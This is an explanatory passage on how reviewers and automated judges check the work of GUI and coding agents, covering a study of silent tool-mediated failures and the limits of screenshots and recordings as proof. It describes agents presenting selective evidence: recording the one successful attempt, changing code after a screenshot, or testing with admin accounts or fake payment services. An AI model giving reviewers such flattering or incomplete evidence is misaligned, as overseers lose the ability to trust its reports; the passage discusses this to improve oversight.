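Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, collected 335 such failures from 40 open-source applications. In one, an agent had to send a WhatsApp message. It typed the text correctly and clicked where the Send button appeared, but its own transparent status window covered the button and received the click, so the message was never sent.

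The list of actions for that run would include a click on Send, so a judge that relies on the list could accept the run even though a fresh screenshot would show the text still in the box. But if the software supplies an old screenshot or reports success before the screen changes, the judge may receive the same false information as the agent.

Of the 335 failures, 119 produced wrong behaviour without a crash or other stop signal. Most of the 335 (55.5%) happened because the software carried on when the next step was invalid or the agent was making no progress. Another 26.3% came from missing, wrong or outdated information about the screen, and 18.2% from reports that no longer matched the real state.

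Shao and colleagues started with 99 confirmed defects from bug reports, then searched the other applications for the same mistakes, so these percentages don't measure how often agents fail in use. The 335 cases show the kinds of fault that exist, including in 17 desktop agents whose records a judge might have to rely on.

### Screenshots as proof for human reviewers

Some coding agents now give screenshots to the people who review their work. When OpenAI upgraded Codex in September 2025, it said the agent could use its own browser to open a page it had built, then attach a screenshot to the proposed code change. Google's Antigravity, introduced that November, also produces browser recordings, which Google presents as an easier way to check an agent's work than reading through its actions.

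Screenshots let a reviewer catch visible faults, such as variant B's squeezed layout, without installing the project. If the agent changes the quantity during a recording, the reviewer can also see that variant C's total doesn't update.

The agent chooses what to show. If it tried the Remove button five times and the button worked once, a recording of the successful attempt looks the same as one from a reliable page. The agent may also have changed the code after taking the screenshot. Unless the tool links the screenshot to a particular version of the code, the reviewer can't tell whether the two match.

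A screenshot doesn't show how the agent set up the test. The agent may have logged in as an administrator, used sample data or replaced the payment service with a fake one that always succeeds. The page could then look perfect but fail for an ordinary customer.

Reviewers also need to compare the screenshot with the request. When Lù and colleagues gave Qwen 3.6 27B their recordings without the requests, it judged 98.9% of them successful, whether or not they matched what the user wanted. A person glancing at a finished-looking page could make the same mistake.

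Even careful people fill in missing evidence. One of Rosset and colleagues' annotators accepted a list of services at several UPS locations because they sounded normal for UPS, although no screenshot showed them. After reading the verifier's objections, the annotator recognised a habit of "filling in gaps with 'likely true' background knowledge". The annotators had the whole trajectory, far more than a reviewer gets from one attached picture.

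An agent can make its evidence easier to check by supplying the exact version of the code, the account and data it used, and the steps to repeat the test.
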